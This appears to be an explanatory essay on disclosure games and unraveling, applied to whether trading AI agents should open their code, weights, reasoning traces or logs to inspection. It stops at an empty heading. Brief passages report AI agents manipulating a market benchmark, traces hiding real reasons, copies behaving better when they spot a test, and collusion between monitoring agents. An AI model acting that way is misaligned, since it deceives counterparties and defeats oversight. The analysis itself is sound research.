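# Voluntary disclosure, unraveling and the pressure on AI agents to become inspectable

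## What is a disclosure game, and what does it mean for an AI agent to be inspectable?

A disclosure game is an economic model in which one party knows a fact about itself, can prove it, and decides how much of it to show before a second party acts. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) traces such games to papers that Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom published in 1980 and 1981. Most standard examples come from markets. A driver can show an insurer a clean record, and a worker can show a new employer what she earns now. A few researchers have since applied the model to AI agents, meaning programs that negotiate, buy and sell for a person or a firm with little supervision. Because these agents are software, another party can, at least in principle, read, copy and run them, which it can't do with a human seller.

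Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent is about to order parts from a supplier's selling agent. It first asks to check the selling agent's code and the logs of its past deliveries. The selling agent declines and repeats its price. What should the purchasing agent infer from the refusal?

From here on, the *agent* is the selling agent, which knows something about itself and decides whether to show it (economists call it the "sender"). The *inspector* is the purchasing agent, also an AI agent, which sees what the agent shows, or that it shows nothing, and then acts (the "receiver"). The agent's *type* is the private fact that the inspector cares about, here how reliably the seller keeps its agreements.

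The inspector starts with a *prior belief* about the type. Suppose half of the selling agents on a market keep 95 percent of their delivery promises and the other half keep 60 percent. Before asking to see a seller's logs, the buyer expects it to keep 77.5 percent. Suppose the buyer also believes that four in five reliable sellers open their logs on request, and one in five unreliable ones do. Out of a hundred sellers, the buyer would then expect ten reliable and forty unreliable ones to refuse. So even though a seller that refuses has said nothing about itself, the buyer lowers the chance that it is reliable from 50 to 20 percent, and the share of promises it is expected to keep from 77.5 to 67 percent.

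In equilibrium, the buyer's guess about which sellers refuse to disclose must match what sellers actually do. Ali, Kleiner and Zhang (2024) define the equilibrium conditions in *From Design to Disclosure*. Each type of agent chooses the disclosure that is best for it, given how the inspector will respond. The inspector chooses its best action given its beliefs, which never contradict the evidence and follow by Bayes' rule from the prior and the agents' actual behaviour. The agent decides what to disclose once it knows its type, and cannot commit beforehand to a policy of openness or secrecy.

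The guess in the example fails this test. If the buyer signs only when it expects a seller to keep at least 70 percent of its promises, a reliable seller that refuses to open its logs loses a contract it could have won by opening them. It would therefore rather open them unless doing so has some drawback, and the buyer's "four in five" is wrong. Economists call it *unraveling* when corrections of this kind push one type after another to disclose.

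### Proof, talk and costly signals

All of this depends on the agent being unable to lie. In the model of Ali and colleagues, which follows Grossman and Milgrom, disclosure is *verifiable*, meaning that an agent can send any message that is true of it, however vague. A seller that keeps 95 percent of its promises can prove that exact figure, prove only that it keeps at least 60 percent, or show nothing. A seller that keeps 60 percent cannot prove that it keeps 90. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) gives the example of a firm that shows investors an audited financial statement. Whether an AI agent's logs can ever meet an auditor's standard is a separate, harder question.

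A selling agent that merely writes "we always deliver on time" engages in *cheap talk*. The claim costs nothing to make, binds nobody and can't be checked. *Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) gives an example in which such talk fails even though both sides would like it to succeed. A buyer values a good at $100, $50 or $10, with probabilities of 5, 30 and 65 percent. The seller's cost is $40 with probability 40 percent and otherwise zero. If they do not talk, the seller posts a price of $50 whatever her cost.

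The buyer then proposes a code in which he says "A" if his value is $100 or $10, and "B" if it is $50. The seller will charge $50 if she hears B. If she hears A, she will charge $100 when her cost is high and $10 when it is zero. If buyers kept to the code, the seller's expected profit would rise from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer with a value of $50 gains nothing by saying B. If he says A instead, he gets the good for $10 six times in ten, an expected gain of $24. Every buyer therefore says A, and the seller, who can foresee this, ignores the message.

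Cheap talk can benefit both sides. In the same paper's car showroom example, buyers differ in favourite colour as well as budget, and a buyer who states a colour, even without proof, raises the expected gains of both buyer and dealer.

In *costly signalling*, the inspector instead learns from what the agent is willing to risk. The selling agent might offer a $1,000 bond, which the buyer keeps if the delivery fails. A seller that keeps 95 percent of its promises would lose $50 on average, while one that keeps 60 percent would lose $400. If the contract is worth $200 to the seller, only the reliable one gains by offering the bond, so the buyer can tell them apart without looking inside either.

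What buyers can infer from a seller's silence depends on whether the seller could have proved its claims. A seller loses nothing by leaving out unverifiable claims, because an unreliable rival could have made the same ones. But if it could easily provide conclusive proof and doesn't, buyers have reason to wonder why.

### Private information between AI agents

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a survey by more than forty researchers, list unequal information among the main sources of trouble between AI agents. They start from the used-car market, where the owner knows the car's condition but the buyer cannot rely on the owner's description, so a good car may go unsold. In their account, information is a strategic asset, so a self-interested party has reason to guard it, and sharing can break down even when both sides would prefer the truth to be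 known.

A bargainer who is unsure what the other side will accept has to weigh asking for more against the risk of refusal, and sometimes loses a deal that would have suited both. Hammond and colleagues add that more capable AI may not fix this by default, because the failure comes from incentives rather than a lack of skill. Deception can make the problem worse. They cite a 2023 experiment by Shearer and colleagues in which a trading agent trained to maximise profit learned to manipulate a financial benchmark, misleading other traders about the market.

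Researchers have begun to test for such behaviour in settings close to the opening case. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) pits a supplier agent against a purchaser agent to see whether the better-informed side exploits its advantage. The remedies Hammond and colleagues propose include new ways for AI agents to disclose private information and to verify what others disclose.

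### What an AI agent could open

An agent is *inspectable* if another party can check facts about its code, weights, reasoning or records. What an inspector learns depends heavily on which of these the agent opens.

Source code is the obvious thing to inspect, and for a simple program it may show everything the program will do. It shows less about an agent that runs on a language model. The code mostly holds the agent's standing instructions, the list of tools it may use, its spending limits, and rules about when to consult a human. The purchasing agent could find out whether the seller is authorized to grant a refund or has been instructed to serve new customers last, but not what the model will decide when the code leaves the choice open.

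That part lies in the weights, the very large set of numbers that are adjusted in training and determine how the model responds to any input. In one sense the weights describe the model's behavior completely, but nobody can tell by reading them that it keeps 95 percent of its promises. An inspector who has the weights can run the model privately as often as they like. They can also search its internals for traces of particular concepts or plans (researchers call this interpretability, and its tools are still partial), or confirm that two agents run on the same model. But they would then also have a copy of what may be the developer's most valuable property.

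Reasoning traces are the working notes that many models write before they act. An inspector could use them to check whether the seller promised a delivery date it expected to miss. But a trace may omit the real reasons for a decision, so finding an incriminating passage is more informative than finding none.

Action logs are the most directly relevant to the opening case, because they let the buyer compare promises with deliveries. Hammond and colleagues see this kind of monitoring as the basis for reputation among agents. But a log covers only the situations that came up and the version of the agent that handled them, so an update to the model can suddenly make a long record of little use.

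Finally, the agent could supply a copy of itself to run in a test environment. Hammond and colleagues point out that the same code can run many times on different inputs, which no human negotiator can offer. The buyer could simulate a hundred contracts in which a better offer arrives after signing, and count how often the copy abandons the contract. This would estimate the agent's behaviour directly, without access to its internals. However, a copy that recognises the test may behave better there than it would in business.

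In practice, an inspector may have only partial information about the other side's program. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, call transparency partial when one side can send questions to a model without seeing its weights, or knows only its model family. They model this by giving the inspector a belief, which assigns a probability to each program the other side might be running. Under full transparency the belief puts all the probability on the true program, and under no transparency it is the same whatever the other side runs.

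### Who decides

In the opening case, the selling agent may have considered the request and refused it, or its developer or the firm that deploys it may have forbidden it to show its logs to anyone. An outsider can't tell who made the decision, but the two possibilities support different conclusions.

An agent that decides for itself whether to disclose can let the decision depend on its own type, and then the calculation with the hundred sellers applies. A developer's rule, however, binds every copy, good or bad. If it makes reliable and unreliable sellers alike refuse, a refusal doesn't change the buyer's estimate, which stays at 77.5 percent. The buyer may still infer something from the developer's choice of rule, but only about the developer's whole range of agents and what the developer stands to lose by opening them to inspection, such as trade secrets.

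Developers also disclose how they train their models, which tests they run and what went wrong last year. Here the type is the company's own conduct, and the inspector is usually a regulator, a customer or the public. Such a disclosure can be true and still reveal little about a given selling agent, because another firm may have added its own instructions and tools. Hammond and colleagues note that deployers might claim to run one kind of agent while running another. A company's decision to publish a safety report under public pressure is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent would open its logs to a trading partner.

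### Programs that read each other

Game theorists studied programs that can read each other well before language models existed. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the basic idea to papers from 1984 and 1988, and Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) gave it its usual form. In Tennenholtz's example, two programmers each submit a program that decides whether to open some disk space to public use. Both do better if both share than if neither does, but each does best by withholding while the other shares. This is the prisoner's dilemma, with sharing as cooperation and withholding as defection, and in its ordinary one-shot version both defect. Tennenholtz lets each program read the other's text first, and considers the program "if the other program is identical to mine, cooperate; otherwise defect". If both programmers submit it, the texts match and both programs cooperate.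 If one programmer submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the programmer who switched earns at most the payoff from mutual defection, which is lower than the payoff from mutual cooperation. Neither can gain by switching, so the pair is a *program equilibrium*.

Matching texts is brittle because two programs that behave identically but are written differently don't match. Later designs use proof or simulation instead. One design in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) cooperates without simulating with a small probability. Otherwise, it simulates the other program and cooperates only if that program cooperates in the simulation. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

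This literature usually takes readable code as given, as Duclaux and colleagues also observe. They let transparency vary, but an outside designer sets what each program may learn. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation in equilibrium. They consider this a danger because the cooperation they have in mind is collusion between AI agents whose job is to check one another.

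In a disclosure game, the agent decides whether to disclose, and secrecy can hurt it because of what the other side infers. If one of Tennenholtz's programmers could submit a sealed program, the matching program would also defect, but only because its rule is to defect unless the two texts are identical. That defection would not depend on any inference about the other player's type, since the model has no hidden types and each player knows the other's payoffs. The purchasing agent in the opening case has no such rule, so if it walks away, it does so because of what it now believes about the seller.

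DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022) combined the two lines of work in *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, which they describe as the first study of program equilibrium under private information. Each player learns its type, then submits a device that reads the other players' devices and decides separately for each player whether to reveal that type to them. DiGiovanni and Clifton thought these abilities were out of reach for the systems of 2022, and offered the model as an upper bound on how well very transparent agents could cooperate.

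## Why is an agent that hides checkable facts assumed to have bad ones?

The opening case has only reliable and unreliable sellers, so working out what a refusal means takes one step. With more than two types of seller, it takes several, because each time a type discloses, the group still refusing gets worse.

Suppose an agent is equally likely to be worth 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 to the inspector, who pays whatever the agent is expected to be worth. The agent knows its own value and can either prove it at no cost or stay silent. If every agent stayed silent, the inspector would pay the average, 50. An agent worth 75 or 100 would get more by proving its value, so it discloses. The inspector can foresee this, and therefore expects a silent agent to be worth 0, 25 or 50 and pays only 25.

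| Types still silent | Payment for silence | Types that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 25, 50, 75, 100 | 50 | 75 and 100 |
| 0, 25, 50 | 25 | 50 |
| 0, 25 | 12.5 | 25 |
| 0 | 0 | none |

At first, the agent worth 50 has no reason to disclose, because it gets 50 by staying silent. Once the two best types have disclosed, a silent agent gets only 25, so the agent worth 50 has to prove its mediocre value to avoid being taken for something worse. The agent worth 25 then discloses for the same reason. The agent worth 0 gets nothing either way, and the inspector can identify it even if it stays silent. The inspector now holds a *sceptical belief*, which means it assumes that a silent agent is of the worst type consistent with its silence.

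These rounds don't have to happen in real time. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, stresses that buyers need no past dealings with a seller to reach the conclusion. They only have to ask which seller would profit from saying nothing. An inspector can therefore apply the argument to an agent it meets only once.

### The general proof

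The argument also holds for values other than these five. Suppose the types that stay silent are not all worth the same. An inspector who knows which types are in the silent group pays their average value, which is less than the best of them is worth. That type can get its full worth by disclosing, so it does, and the same reasoning then applies to the best type among those that remain. This stops only when all the silent types have the same value, which must be the lowest possible. If only agents worth 50 stayed silent, the inspector would pay 50 for a silent agent, and agents worth 0 or 25 would stay silent too in order to collect it.

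When values vary continuously, the rounds never run out. Jiang, in *Module 4*, a set of lecture slides from Duke University, uses a firm whose value is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Silence earns 1/2, then 1/4, then 1/8, and so on without ever reaching zero. Jiang therefore asks where the process could come to rest. Suppose that all firms below some value v* stay silent. A firm worth exactly v* must be indifferent between disclosing, which earns v*, and silence, which earns the average value of the silent firms:

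v* = E[v | v ≤ v*]

With evenly spread values the right-hand side is v*/2, and the only number equal to half of itself is zero.

In these examples the agent proves its exact value or nothing, but the argument also works for vague statements. In Grossman's example, a seller knows how many apples are in a closed box, which could hold up to 100, and may label it "at least six apples". The buyer should conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. If the box has no label, the buyer should assume that it is empty. The same reasoning applies when an agent proves only that it is worth 25, 75 or 100. An agent worth 100 would have proved that exact value, so the inspector rules out 100. An agent worth 75 would then also have done better with an exact proof, so the agent must be worth 25.

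Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, has a shorter proof that covers vague reports as well. Write θ for the agent's worth, x for everything the agent knows, and r(x) for what it reports. Since the agent could always have reported everything, it will choose r(x) only if this makes it look at least as good:

E[θ | x] ≤ E[θ | r(x)] for every x

Averaged over all possible x, however, the two sides are equal, because both averages are the prior expectation of θ. If one quantity is never below another and the two have the same average, they must be equal everywhere. In the five-type example, one agent of each type is worth 250 in total, and an inspector whose beliefs are right on average assigns them 250 in total. Each agent gets at least its own value, because it can always prove that value. For one agent to get more than it is worth, another would have to get less, and that agent would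 disclose instead.

The proof works only if the inspector responds to evidence. If a buyer ordered the same quantity whatever the salesman showed him, the salesman would have no reason to show anything, and the buyer would lose nothing by ignoring empty reports. Neither could do better by changing only his own behavior. Milgrom sets this outcome aside as unnatural because a buyer given precise and relevant information would be unlikely to keep ignoring it. He therefore uses a stricter notion, *sequential equilibrium*, in which the buyer must act in his own interest after every possible report, including reports he never expected to see.

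### Four papers on one idea

The idea grew out of George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of the used-car market, where buyers pay a price that reflects average quality. Owners of above-average cars therefore leave the market, and the average falls. Viscusi (1978), in *A Note on "Lemons" Markets with Quality Certification*, considered what happens if above-average sellers can get certified instead of leaving. Using examples from the labour market, he described a process that "unravels from the top down". The best sellers have the most to gain from certification. Once they are certified, the average quality of the uncertified drops, which gives the next best a reason to follow.

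In both markets, an average price is always worst for the best members of the group, so they try to leave. Akerlof's car owners keep their cars and no trade happens, while Viscusi's participants get certified and go on trading.

*Disclosure Laws and Take-Over Bids* (Grossman and Hart, 1980) considers a bidder who wants to buy a company's shares and whom the law may require to state his purpose. Grossman then generalised their result to the quality of any product, asking what a duty to disclose would add to a ban on lying. He thought the answer fairly obvious for competing sellers, since good sellers will disclose to set themselves apart. So he studied the case most favourable to concealment, a monopolist selling a new product to customers he will never see again. Even this seller ends up disclosing everything, so under Grossman's assumptions the duty would add nothing.

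Half of Grossman's paper is about facts that a seller cannot prove at a reasonable cost, such as how well a car is built, but that affect something everyone can later observe, such as whether it breaks down. Suppose the purchasing agent from the opening case is ordering a batch of parts worth $100 to the buyer if it arrives on time and $40 if it is late. A seller that promises to pay $60 if the parts are late removes the buyer's risk, so the buyer will pay up to $100 without needing to know how reliable the seller is.

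Now suppose a seller offers only $30 for lateness, at a price of $95. A seller that keeps 95 percent of its promises would not make this offer, because it would keep $93.50 on average, compared with $97 under the full guarantee. A seller that keeps 60 percent would make it, because it would keep $83 instead of $76. The buyer should take the partial guarantee as a sign of an unreliable seller. On these terms that seller's parts are worth only $88, so the buyer should decline.

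In Grossman's equilibrium every type of seller offers the full guarantee, so it does not matter to the buyer which sellers are reliable. By contrast, only the reliable seller would post the $1,000 bond described earlier, so the buyer can use the bond to identify that seller.

Milgrom's paper set up the problem in the form that later work mostly uses. A salesman on commission has several pieces of data about a product and chooses which to show, and the buyer then decides how many units to order. Milgrom called this a persuasion game and meant it to cover courtrooms and regulators as well as shops. He described the buyer's attitude as extreme scepticism.

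He also worked out a version in which the buyer can take in only a limited number of observations. The salesman shows the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that each of the others is no better than the weakest one shown. An AI agent with ten thousand logged deals would be in a similar position if its inspector had time to read only twenty. The inspector should expect to see the twenty best. The agent had no way to show the other 9,980, so the inspector should not conclude that they are all as bad as they could be.

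In *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, Jin, Luca and Martin (2015) credit all four papers with the result and summarize it as "no news is bad news".

### What the argument assumes

The agent must first be able to prove the fact. Grossman's clear examples are the number of oranges in a box and the weight of a diamond. A claim that a product will make the buyer happy can't be proved, because no third party could verify it. The check can come after the sale if the seller guarantees the claim, and buyers would treat a claim without a guarantee as if the seller had said nothing. The proof must also be easy to explain. A doctor could not show a patient in detail what he had contributed to the study of ulcers without first giving them about four years of medical training.

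For AI agents, the assumption is that some fact about an agent's code, weights, reasoning or records helps predict its behavior, that the agent can show this fact but cannot fake it, and that the inspector can understand it.

The literature is less settled on how exact the proof has to be. *Separating Equilibria with Imperfect Certification* contests De and Nabar's (1991) claim that unraveling fails when certification is imperfect, arguing that the types can still separate fully once the model includes the buyer's decision whether to buy. Coarse proof causes a different problem. In *False Modesty*, Harbaugh and To (2017) study agents that can show only that they have passed some standard, while the inspector has a little information of its own. If the standard is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which no agent shows its pass, because the inspector would assume that any agent showing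 one had barely passed. An AI agent whose only evidence is a pass on a common safety test would be in this position, whereas one that could prove its exact failure rate would be closer to Grossman's seller.

Disclosure must also be free, and the inspector must have no use for the information except to judge the agent's type. If proof takes money or effort, a middling agent may decide it isn't worth providing. If the proof also exposes a trade secret or a weakness that others can exploit, even an excellent agent may prefer silence. For AI, this means assuming that an agent can open its logs or weights at negligible expense, and that nobody will use what they find there to copy, attack or outbargain it.

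The inspector has to know that the agent could have disclosed. Jiang's argument requires that the manager always has the information and that the market knows he has it. Milgrom notes that his own model assumes a lot here. In it, the buyer can verify both the product data and a statement such as "I have reported everything I know", so he always notices when the salesman holds something back. An inspector of AI agents would likewise have to know that the records exist, that the agent has all of them, and that its developer lets it show them.

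DiGiovanni and Clifton rely on the same condition. In their example, two countries must divide a territory or fight over it, and one doesn't know whether the other's army is strong. They argue that a strong country would prove its strength if the proof revealed nothing else. A refusal would then show that the country is weak, but only if it is common knowledge that the country could have proved its strength.

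Unraveling requires every type to benefit from any improvement in the inspector's opinion of it. This requirement fails if the inspector in the five-type example doesn't set a price but only decides whether to sign a standard contract, and signs if it expects a value of at least 40. If every type stays silent, the expected value is 50 and the inspector signs. Even an agent worth 100 gains nothing by proving its worth, so all five types can stay silent. If the inspector demands at least 60, the two best types have to disclose, but the other three have no reason to disclose because they wouldn't get the contract either way. For AI agents, the assumption is that being thought a little more reliable always brings a slightly better price, more work or less supervision.

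Finally, the inspector has to reason correctly, and the agent has to expect it to. The inspector must know roughly how common each type is, understand what the agent wants, and carry the argument through all its rounds. If it stops after the first, it pays 25 for a silent agent, and the agents worth 0 and 25 have no reason to disclose. People seem to stop early. In laboratory games, Jin and colleagues found that they trusted silence too much. An inspector that is an AI agent would have to draw the sceptical conclusion and then act on it. Milgrom could dismiss the case of a buyer who resolves to ignore all evidence, because a person can hardly keep such a resolution. A program can, so the argument must explicitly assume that its instructions leave it free to respond to whatever the other side discloses.

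### Several parties, and types with no clear ranking

In the models so far, one agent discloses and one inspector responds. In *Strategic Information Revelation* (Okuno-Fujiwara, Postlewaite and Suzumura, 1990), several parties hold private information, and each can make certified statements about what it knows before they play a game with one another. The paper gives conditions under which everyone reveals everything, and examples where they don't. According to Harbaugh and To, one condition is that every type has a verifiable message of its own.

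When several parties are involved, it may not be obvious which facts count as bad. A supplier's agent might want customers to believe that the supplier's costs are high, so that they accept a high price, but want rivals to believe that those costs are low, so that they stay out of the market. If the agent doesn't disclose the costs, it is unclear whether the others should assume high costs or low ones.

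Hagenbach, Koessler and Perez-Richet (2014), in *Certifiable Pre-Play Communication*, answer questions of this kind by looking at which types would like to pass for which others, without ranking the types. In a diagram of these incentives, an arrow runs from one type to another whenever an agent of the first type would gain if the other parties took it for the second. In the five-type example, all the arrows point from lower values to higher ones.

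Suppose an agent stays silent or makes a vague statement that several types could have made. The others can safely assume it came from a particular type if no arrow leads to that type from any of the rest. Hagenbach and colleagues call this a "worst case type". No other type gains by passing for it, so no type gains by being vague. If the arrows never form a cycle, every group of types contains a worst case type. You can find it by starting at any type in the group and following the arrows within the group backwards. With a finite number of types and no cycles, the path must end at a type that none of these arrows reaches. In the five-type example, it ends at 0.

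Types can want to look worse than they are without creating a cycle. Hagenbach and colleagues show that full disclosure is possible whenever the gains from passing for another type have *increasing differences*. This means one can order the types so that a higher type always gains more, or loses less, than a lower one from looking a step higher.

Even an ordinary audit can create a cycle. Suppose a purchasing agent has time to check a seller's delivery records or its invoices, but not both. Some sellers deliver late and hide it, some pad their invoices, and some do neither. A seller pays a $40 penalty if the audit uncovers its fault. If the purchasing agent knows which fault a seller has, it checks the right records and the seller pays the $40. If it knows only that the seller has one of the two faults, and chooses at random what to check, the seller pays $20 on average.

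The late seller would therefore like to pass for the invoice padder, and vice versa. If the buyer takes silence as a sign of padded invoices, the late seller escapes by staying silent, and if it takes silence as a sign of late deliveries, the invoice padder does. No belief about silence can make both of them confess. The honest seller can prove that it has neither fault and so avoid the audit. Unraveling thus stops after one round, with the buyer knowing that a silent seller has something to hide but not what it is.

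Even without cycles, the result is weaker than the five-type example might suggest. Hagenbach and colleagues show that an equilibrium with full disclosure exists, which does not rule out others in which the parties reveal less. DiGiovanni and Clifton, who cite the result, make the stronger claim that full unraveling is guaranteed in this case. Cycles do appear to matter in practice. Hagenbach and Perez-Richet's *Communication with Evidence in the Lab* reports experiments in which the players who had to interpret disclosures did better in games without cycles, while the players who decided what to disclose did better in games with them.

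## When can an agent refuse inspection without being assumed the worst?

The standard argument for full unraveling assumes that every agent can prove its worth for free and that the inspector knows the agents can do this. If either assumption fails, even slightly, some agents may be able to stay silent, and the inspector then has to value them more highly than the worst of them deserves. The economic models behind these results were about firms, banks and professors, so applying them to AI agents is an extrapolation.

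### When proof costs something

Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, and Verrecchia (1983) modeled disclosure as having a fixed cost. Suppose an agent's worth is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the inspector pays what it expects the agent to be worth, and proving that worth costs 0.1. For an AI agent, this cost might be the computing bill for a test, the work of removing customers' names from a log, or the harm a rival could do with a weakness it finds in the log.

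If every agent stayed silent, the inspector would pay 0.5. An agent that discloses receives its worth minus 0.1, so those worth more than 0.6 disclose. The remaining agents are worth 0.3 on average, so those worth more than 0.4 disclose next. The cut-off then falls to 0.3, 0.25 and 0.225. Each round halves its distance to 0.2, so it never falls below 0.2.

The resting point also follows from the earlier condition that an agent at the cut-off v* is indifferent. With a cost c, disclosure gives it v* − c, and silence still gives it v*/2:

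v* − c = v*/2, so v* = 2c

If disclosure costs 0.1, the lowest fifth of agents stay silent and the inspector pays each of them 0.1. An agent worth 0.15 would keep only 0.05 if it disclosed, so it prefers silence. The inspector can tell that a silent agent is in the lowest fifth, but not where in that fifth. Once the cost reaches one half, even the best agent gains nothing by disclosing, and the inspector learns nothing from silence.

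Jovanovic concluded that markets produce too much disclosure, and that a government should subsidise sales made without disclosure. In the example, four in five agents spend 0.1 each on proof, yet the average payment is still 0.5, so the proof only changes how the total is divided among the agents. He warned that his conclusion may depend on special features of his model, particularly the assumption that nobody can misrepresent the facts.

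### When some agents have nothing to show

The second standard model comes from Dye (1985) and from Jung and Kwon's *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988). Disclosure is free in this model, but some agents cannot disclose, and the inspector can't tell them from agents that won't. In these papers, the agents are managers who may have no information to disclose. Similarly, an AI agent may run on a platform that keeps no logs, and an outsider may be unable to verify this.

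Suppose each agent has probability p of being able to disclose, regardless of its worth. Agents that can disclose do so if they are worth more than some cut-off t. An agent worth exactly t is indifferent between disclosing and staying silent, so the inspector must value a silent agent at t.

As in Milgrom's proof, the inspector's payments must be right on average. The agents that could disclose but don't make up a share pt of all agents. They are worth t/2 on average, so the inspector overpays them by t/2 each. The agents that cannot disclose make up a share 1 − p and are worth 1/2 on average, so it underpays them by 1/2 − t each. The two totals must match:

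pt × t/2 = (1 − p) × (1/2 − t)

Doubling both sides gives pt² = (1 − p)(1 − 2t). Adding (1 − p)t² to each side turns this into t² = (1 − p)(1 − t)². Taking square roots and solving for t then gives the cut-off:

t = √(1 − p) / (1 + √(1 − p))

| Chance that an agent can disclose | Cut-off, which is also the payment for silence | Share of all agents that are silent | Share of silent agents that could have disclosed |
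|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 75% | 0.33 | 50% | 50% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 3% | 97% |

When 99 percent of agents can disclose, nine agents that could disclose stay silent for every one that cannot. Observers cannot tell them apart, so they value every silent agent at 0.09, even though those that cannot disclose are worth 0.5 on average.

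Neither model has a point where refusal suddenly becomes impossible. Halving the cost of proof halves the number of agents that stay silent. As more agents become able to disclose, the amount silent agents are paid falls slowly at first and then faster, but near the end the number of agents unable to disclose has to fall by three quarters for that payment to halve. If AI agents behave like the agents in these models, refusing inspection will gradually become untenable as logging becomes standard and checks become cheaper, and middling agents would accept inspection long before the worst ones.

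Jung and Kwon also suggest a way to catch some of the agents that hide. Suppose three quarters of agents can disclose, and an agent worth 0.25 claims to have no logs and is paid 0.33. A customer then complains in public, and the inspector cuts the payment to 0.15. The agent would now do better to produce the logs and show that it is worth more than that, but doing so would reveal that it had them all along.

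### When only the agent knows its cost

Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu (2026), in *Random Disclosure Costs*, join the two models. Each agent has its own disclosure cost, which it knows and the inspector doesn't. If the cost is the same for everyone, this is Jovanovic's model. If it is zero for some agents and infinite for the rest, it is Dye's. Write x for an agent's worth, c for its cost and P for the payment for silence. The agent discloses if x − c is at least P, so the inspector must pay

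P = E[x | x < P + c]

The cut-off is higher when both obstacles are present than when only one is. With a cost of 0.1 and a 75 percent chance that an agent can disclose, it is 0.44, compared with 0.20 for the cost alone and 0.33 for the uncertainty alone.

Bertomeu and colleagues give a condition for full unraveling when the lowest possible worth is zero. An equilibrium in which every agent discloses exists if and only if x − c ≥ 0 with probability one, meaning that no agent's proof costs more than the agent is worth. At worst, an inspector assumes that a silent agent is worth nothing. An agent whose worth minus the cost of proof is at least zero gains nothing by staying silent under that assumption, but an agent that would end up below zero stays silent whatever the inspector believes. A fixed cost of 0.1 violates the condition because some agents are worth less than 0.1.

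A disclosure cost therefore need not stop unraveling, although accounting researchers have often written as if it did. Suppose each agent loses a quarter of its worth by disclosing, perhaps because better agents' logs reveal more valuable methods. An agent that discloses keeps three quarters of its worth, so if the inspector pays silent agents P, those worth less than 4P/3 stay silent. They are worth 2P/3 on average. Since this is always less than P, the inspector keeps lowering its payment until every agent discloses.

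If proof costs three quarters of an agent's worth, the condition still holds, but complete silence is also an equilibrium. The inspector pays 0.5 for a silent agent, and even the best agent would keep only 0.25 by disclosing. To choose between these outcomes, Bertomeu and colleagues use a test that Farrell proposed in 1993 for cheap talk. If everyone expects full disclosure, an agent could ask the inspector to treat it as average, on the grounds that every type would rather receive 0.5 than prove its worth. That claim is true, so an inspector that believes it pays the right price on average. Full disclosure therefore fails the test, and they show that it fails whenever an equilibrium with some silence exists. Their condition establishes when full unraveling is possible, but not when to expect it.

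The outcome also depends on how bad the worst agents can be. If worth is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the agent at the cut-off v* is worth v*/2 more than the average silent agent. This gap shrinks as the cut-off falls, so any fixed cost of disclosure eventually exceeds it and unraveling stops. Bertomeu and colleagues give an example in which extremely bad agents are common enough that the gap never falls below 1. At any cost under 1, the agent at the cut-off always prefers to disclose, so no equilibrium with partial disclosure exists. This suggests that silence should be harder to sustain for an AI agent that could cause almost unlimited losses than for one whose worst failure is a late parcel, even if inspection costs both the same.

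More uncertainty about the cost of disclosure makes disclosure less likely if costs follow a normal distribution and their average is low enough or their spread wide enough. Bertomeu and colleagues fit this model to 19,060 yearly observations of whether firms published an earnings forecast. A model with one fixed cost predicts that no firm volunteers news below a certain level, but many firms in the data volunteered very bad news. The estimated cost averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 4.0, both measured in standard deviations of earnings surprises. About a third of the observations would therefore have a negative cost, meaning that the firm gained from disclosing apart from any effect on its share price. The estimates assume that a firm's cost is unrelated to its news. Without that assumption, more than one set of estimates could fit the data.

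### Inspectors who want different things

In all these models, the agent knows what the inspector likes. De Meza (1984) found in *Private disclosure* that a truthful monopolist may reveal too little, even if disclosure is free, when buyers disagree about what counts as better. Bond and Zeng (2022), in *Silence is safest*, add that the agent may not know which kind of buyer it faces. Their summary for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also titled *Silence is Safest*, gives the example of a politician who could publish his old tax returns. He doesn't know whether voters would prefer a high income, as a sign of success, or a low one, which would excuse the little tax he paid.

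An AI agent could face the same problem over how often it stops to consult a human. Suppose agents do so for 10, 50 or 90 percent of their decisions, and 90-percent agents are twice as common as 10-percent agents. Half of the customers want caution and pay $1 for each percentage point. The other half want speed and pay $1 for each point below 100. A 90-percent agent that proves its rate gets either $90 or $10, depending on the customer. If the 10-percent and 90-percent agents all stay silent, customers expect a silent agent to consult a human 63 percent of the time, and pay it $63 or $37. Disclosure and silence both bring $50 on average, but the payment varies less under silence, so an agent that dislikes risk stays silent. A 50-percent agent discloses because it then gets $50 from either kind of customer.

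Not knowing the audience isn't enough on its own to keep agents silent. If six in ten customers wanted caution, and agents cared only about their average income, a 90 would expect $58 from disclosing and a 50 would expect $50. The 90s would then disclose first, and the usual unraveling would follow. Bond and Zeng find that silence becomes more common as agents become more averse to risk, and less common as inspectors become more averse to it.

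Whether an AI agent is averse to risk in this sense probably depends on who bears the result. A firm that runs thousands of copies earns close to the average across its contracts, so it has little reason to play safe on any one of them. But it can't spread the risk this way if it has to publish a single record that all its customers and a regulator will read.

### Decisions with only a few outcomes

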